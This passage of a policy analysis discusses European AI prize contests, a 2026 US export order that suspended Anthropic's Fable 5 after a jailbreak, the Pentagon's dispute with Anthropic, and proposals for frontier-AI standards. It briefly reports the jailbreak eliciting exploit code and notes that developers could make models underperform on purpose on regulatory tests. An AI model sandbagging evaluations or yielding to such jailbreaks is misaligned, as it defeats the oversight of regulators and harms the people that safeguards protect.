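Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, did what the contest asked. Its *Notes from the Lab* (2025) records that Tilde finished the model's basic training by July 2025, about a year after winning. The model has 30 billion parameters and a licence that also allows commercial use. EuroHPC gave Tilde more computing time, including 1.2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER to adapt the model for practical uses.

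The other results look weaker. The French company Lingua Custodia, now called Dragon LLM, produced a new design with 3.6 billion parameters, and the European Commission promises larger versions in *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers*. Unbabel, a Portuguese translation company, still listed its model as "coming soon" in Martins's slides in March 2025, nine months after the award.

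Textgain, a Belgian company, was building a model to detect hate speech. According to Techzine's *Belgian Textgain develops LLM to detect hate speech*, the model was expected in summer 2025. In December 2025, Textgain updated public files for a model with 7 billion parameters. The file names suggest that Textgain started from OLMo 2, an American open model, instead of training its own from scratch. The files may be intermediate versions.

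Of the four winners, only Tilde clearly met the target. Because the Commission had chosen four, it still got a usable model, but a single prize might have gone to one of the others. Domyn is a safer choice than most of the 2024 winners were, because it had already trained models of roughly the right size.

Textgain also decided not to release its finished model openly. Its chief executive, Guy De Pauw, explained in The Brussels Times' *The Belgian company building the world's first AI model* that people could use the model to produce hate speech at scale. The 2024 rules allowed Textgain to withhold it because winners could publish findings instead of a model. The 2026 rules require open weights, so the announced terms do not let Domyn withhold its model if its tests reveal a danger. An AGI contract should let the developer withhold a model for safety reasons, but someone else should check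 those reasons.

### Germany's staged contest

SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, started a very different contest in 2026. Its Next Frontier AI Challenge offers €125 million to up to ten teams over two years, and SPRIND takes no shares in return. Teams had to apply by the end of May and set up a European legal entity. The sums Claw Times reports for each stage add up to almost exactly the announced total.

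| Stage | Teams, at most | Length (months) | Each team gets up to (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a new approach | 10 | 7 | 3 | 30 |
| Engineering | 6 | 8 | 8 | 48 |
| Working prototype | 3 | 9 | 15.5 | 46.5 |

A team that fails at the first stage costs the agency at most €3 million. If every stage is full, about €45 million will go to teams that don't reach the final stage. That is over a third of the budget, but the agency can watch the teams work before it makes its largest payments. The Commission, by contrast, had to judge Domyn on its proposal and its past models.

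SPRIND also leaves the method to the applicants, much like the open Air Force competitions that Howell and colleagues studied. SPRIND's *1st stage of the Challenge* excludes gradual improvements to existing designs and calls for new ones. The jury includes researchers, investors and people who have worked at frontier laboratories. SPRIND says the jury's decisions focus on "breakthrough potential rather than cataloguing weaknesses". This makes sense for finding bold research, where most failures do little harm. It would be a bad way to choose who builds AGI, because a weakness in security or testing could matter more than all of a team's strengths.

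The competition's funding would not be enough for a team to build a frontier model. A team that wins every stage gets €26.5 million, roughly what OpenAI spends on compute in five hours. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* reports that the three winners could receive up to €1 billion in further funding. A staged contest for AGI would have the same problem, because small early stages show which teams are good at building small models, and the last stage has to be enormous.

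### Relying on one winner

The newsletter aicentral criticises the Commission for making Europe's whole frontier strategy depend on one consortium, with no fallback if EUROPA fails. In its interpretation, the Commission chose a single prize because frontier AI needs more concentrated resources than several smaller awards could provide.

That reasoning would be stronger if the prize were larger. Even if JUPITER, LUMI and Leonardo spent a whole year training one model, they would provide only about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4 used. EUROPA gets 2.5% of that, which leaves it far below the frontier even without sharing. Two prizes of 2.5% would have kept EUROPA's model the same size and left 95% of the machines' capacity for other research.

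But the criticism goes too far in treating EUROPA as Europe's only attempt. Mistral continues with private money, EFAI will have about 14 times as many GPU-hours a year as EUROPA if the chips are similar, and SPRIND is paying for other approaches. The 2024 contest also suggests a cheap fallback. When EuroHPC offered extra time on another supercomputer, AI-BOOST gave 800,000 GPU-hours to the fifth-ranked bidder, the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. If EUROPA fell badly behind, the Commission could turn to its second-ranked bidder, provided that bidder was good.

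*歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026) reports that by the end of October 2026 the consortium planned to release its model in 2027. On 20 October, Domyn had released Domyn Edge, a small model with 4 billion parameters that it trained on 13 trillion tokens using Leonardo. This shows that the company can work on a EuroHPC machine, but by the six-operations rule the run took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a thirtieth of the prize's compute.

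Sharka named two remaining obstacles: raising more investment and persuading European companies to use European models. The prize removes neither. Governments could help with the second by promising to use the model if it passes agreed tests, as Gavi promised to buy vaccines, but they would have to specify how good the model must be.

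## The United States and its AI companies in 2026

The American government can already stop the country's leading AI developers from selling a model, even though it doesn't own them. It did this to Anthropic in June 2026. Earlier that year, it had shut Anthropic out of defence contracts because the two could not agree on how the military might use the company's models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

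Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of approved organisations for defending against cyberattacks.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how the chief executive of Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic, passed the findings on to the government.

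On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

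Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including a small and much weaker one, could write the same attack code. Anthropic was not a neutral judge of this, but others can easily check the claim.

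The government may have had another reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government never raised this. The way the dispute ended also suggests the jailbreak was the main concern.

### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate export regulation lets the department notify an individual company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that the company's product will reach military intelligence services in countries such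 as China and Russia.

Both provisions fit the case badly. Someone in Paris who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives answers, but the model stays on a computer elsewhere. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. The rule on military intelligence also names particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered the whole world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

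The government would probably have a stronger legal case for stopping a company from sending model weights abroad, because a copy of the weights crosses the border. The Commerce Department wrote a rule on exporting weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Limits on exporting weights matter for an AGI project whose members want to keep copies of the model in several countries. Lutnick's letter also covered re-exports. On the American view of the law, an engineer in Germany who already had a copy might need a US licence to share it with a Japanese colleague.

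Hoefer worries mainly about precedent. The department did not publish its letter or consult anyone affected by it. If officials keep acting this way, a series of private letters could work like a general rule that nobody has debated.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

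Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

In response to the temporary order, whose legality was doubtful, Anthropic also made promises that would outlast it. The company would give government testers early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign staff to work with them, provide computing power for government research, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. Some of this continued existing cooperation. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* cites a letter, seen by Bloomberg, in which Lutnick also said the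 company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, without being ordered to, and offered it first to a small group of customers the administration had approved. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Altman said he didn't mind extensive safety tests, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

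### What the allies could do about it

Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries, including some water and power suppliers, had been using Mythos to check their computer systems. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but neither the testing nor the use of Mythos gave the allies any say.

The order came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in France. Several delegations raised it with Lutnick over dinner, and they discussed a scheme to give trusted countries or companies access, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that Britain lobbied for an exemption and that Washington gave it "zero chance". Britain did not get an exemption, and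 whether it formally asked for one is disputed. The first exemptions went to American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over Mythos access for its partners abroad.

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagreed about how Europe should respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said Europe must build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not match Fable or Mythos and should secure access through contracts linked to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats.

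The contracts alone would not have helped in June, because Anthropic could not lawfully have served its European customers whatever it had promised them. The trade threats might have helped, because they put pressure on the government that gave the order. But the episode lasted less than three weeks, and a large group of countries would struggle to agree on sanctions in that time.

The rule on employees may be the most worrying detail for an international AGI project. MacAskill's plan has nine founding countries, and a similar letter could bar citizens of eight of them from their own project, even if they worked in the same building as their American colleagues. The founders should ask for a permanent exemption in American law before they pay for anything.

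### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department had agreed to a contract with Anthropic that did not allow the military to use the company's model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts be changed within 180 days to allow "any lawful use", according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

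On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports two threats made at the meeting. The government might declare the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to take the technology on its own terms. Rozenshtein points out that these threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable.

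Anthropic refused, and Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation on 27 February. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and forbade other contractors to use the company on defence work. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

Hegseth used two laws for the designation, so there are two court cases. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation in August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked an order by President Trump that banned the company from the whole government. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic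 asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November.

The Washington majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would redesign Claude to refuse tasks the military needed. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but they held that a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. In her view, the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

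The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the court that the real problem was trust, because Anthropic might add "new red lines" later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Her concern was reasonable, since nobody can list in advance everything an army will want from AI, and the department would often have had to ask its contractor for permission. But it could have let the contract end and bought from someone else. Other leading companies had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had done so for classified work too. The designation went much further because it also restricted whom other firms could hire. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business as a result.

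The members of an international project might agree that no country may use their model for surveillance, and have the contractor train the model to refuse. By the Washington court's reasoning, American officials might then designate the contractor a supply-chain risk for keeping its promise to the other members. The designation would not stop the project, but the prospect of it could make a company with large defence contracts unwilling to join.

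### What the government can compel

The Defense Production Act gives the president several powers, which Rozenshtein thinks differ greatly in strength. The government regularly uses its well-established right to have its orders filled first, and could use it to demand time on a developer's computers ahead of all other customers, including an international body. India's halt to vaccine exports had much the same effect on COVAX.

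The act also lets the president allocate companies' services and require companies to accept contracts. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War. It is unclear whether the president can use it to force a company to supply something it does not already make. The government could argue that Claude without the contract's restrictions is the same product on different terms. It would have a harder time forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product.

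Hegseth's threat could be useful even if he lost that argument. A company that disobeys an order under the act risks criminal penalties, so it would probably comply first and go to court afterward. An international body could offer a contractor money but couldn't protect its executives from prosecution.

### The companies' proposals

When Lutnick sent his first letter, the United States had only a voluntary system for checking new models. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The shutdown gave the companies an obvious reason to want more predictable rules.

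On 14 July, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release. He took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Most of the proposed body's board would be independent experts. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI supported the plan within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

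The standards body would also decide which developers were covered by choosing a set of benchmarks. Any company whose model reached the required scores would count as a "Frontier Lab", wherever it was based. The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* reports that the tests would change every quarter at first. Benchmark scores track a model's abilities more closely than a fixed limit on compute does. But a developer could avoid the rules by making its model do badly on the tests, so the body would need some tests that developers had not seen.

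Companies would submit their models voluntarily at first, so they would face no penalty. Later, a model that failed could not go on sale in the United States. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning to set up their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that they had first wanted federal oversight. A private body would be quicker to create, but it could bind only the companies that joined. By contrast, FINRA, a private regulator, has power over stockbrokers because American law requires most of them to belong to it.

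Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, and in June he called for one with legal power to block unsafe models. The bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress was weaker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The jailbreak that led to the June shutdown would almost certainly not have met that standard. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

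In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed requiring developers to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government would be able to block risky training. A company with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The evaluators inside laboratories would partly solve the principal-agent problem, since they could see how hard engineers had looked for faults.

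Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The suggested measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. That is a serious weakness, because companies would have strong reasons to get around the limits.

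Outside the industry, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that a regulator set minimum standards that could never be weakened. It would also let the government intervene in an emergency, subject to prompt court review.

| Proposal | Who could stop a developer | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July | The standards body, once its tests are compulsory | Before a model goes on sale in the United States |
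| ARI, August | The government, with prompt review by a court | When an imminent threat outruns the standards |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | The government, if it convinces a court | When a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei, November | The government | Before risky training |
| OpenAI, November | The developers, by agreement | Before a model passes an agreed limit |

Only Amodei's and OpenAI's plans clearly cover models that a company has not yet tried to release. For AGI, this is probably the most important difference between the proposals, because a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months without releasing it.

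### Do the rules protect the leading companies?

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He meant that an industry can shape its own regulation to keep competitors out. Large companies can afford tests and evaluators more easily than small ones. Hassabis's plan could also keep Chinese models off the American market, including free ones that compete with products from the companies funding the standards body.

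ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that developers should contribute their expertise, but that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them".

Supporters can reply that Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities, and that the leading companies would face the tests first. This partly answers the charge. A small company would have no extra costs until its model reached the frontier, but it would then face all of them at once, just as it began to threaten the leaders.

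Amodei's waiting period has a similar effect. Suppose one company is 30 days ahead of its nearest rival and each must wait 90 days (the figures are invented). The leader starts and finishes its wait first, so it is still 30 days ahead at the end. The rule therefore slows both companies without changing their order, unless a developer in another country ignores it and gains 90 days on both. Leaving the order unchanged isn't a serious flaw if the aim is safety, but it helps explain why a leading company might accept the delay.

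ARI's remedy is for the government to set the standards, but by Judge Lin's account, the same government had just punished a developer for its opinions. A regulator with independent experts and quick access to a court looks safer than either a group of companies or a minister who can act by private letter.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

All these proposals leave the decisions to Americans. Hassabis hoped American standards would become the starting point for international ones. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* doubts that foreign developers would submit to an American body, except to sell in the American market. In June, China had called for a global AI organisation open to every country and not led by the United States.

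In September, 22 leaders took a position between these two positions, calling for an institution that could set standards and help verify them. But the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France, which are home to nearly all the leading developers, did not sign the call.

The missing signatures also limit what the UN could do. All four countries can veto Security Council decisions, so any one of them could stop the Council from making the new institution's standards binding. The General Assembly could still set up an institution by majority vote, but it could not make a great power take part, as the atomic plan of 1946 showed.

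Since the call, Altman has described an international inspectorate to his staff, and seven European governments have launched EFAI. Neither step creates the institution the leaders asked for.

### Acting against the host state

If an international body wanted to stop work that the American government wanted to continue, it could cancel its contract with the company and withhold further payment. But it could not enter a data centre in Texas without permission, and the company could carry on with American money. If the other members had kill switches, they could stop the machines those switches controlled, but not the company's other computers.

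The body would be even weaker if the American government wanted to stop something that the members wanted to continue. Defying Lutnick's letter could have led to criminal charges, while breaking a contract costs a company money, so a sensible contractor would obey the letter. The host state can also draw a company away from an international body, as the United States did when The Metals Company applied for an American permit to mine the seabed.

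The members would still control their own markets, so they could ban the sale there of any model the body had not tested. This would matter to companies with customers all over the world. The members could also hire engineers and keep computers outside the United States, and they could ask to send evaluators into American laboratories alongside the US government's own. The US government might accept foreign evaluators more readily than a foreign veto, and the members would at least learn of a danger early.

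The contract could limit the damage from a sudden order. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout June, and an AGI developer could agree to keep an earlier version running on computers in other member countries. The body would need American permission to send the weights there, so it should get a licence before making its largest payments. It could also hold back part of the price until delivery, so that members wouldn't pay in full for a model they couldn't use.

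A treaty could go further and require the host state to give notice and reasons before it restricted the project. An American president might ignore this requirement in an emergency. Congress could strengthen the promise by writing it into American law, because the contractor could then ask an American court to enforce it. Courts can act fairly quickly. In the Defense Department dispute, Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March, and the judge suspended the designation on 26 March, according to a later brief (Anthropic, 2026). That took 17 days, one day less than the controls on Fable 5 lasted.
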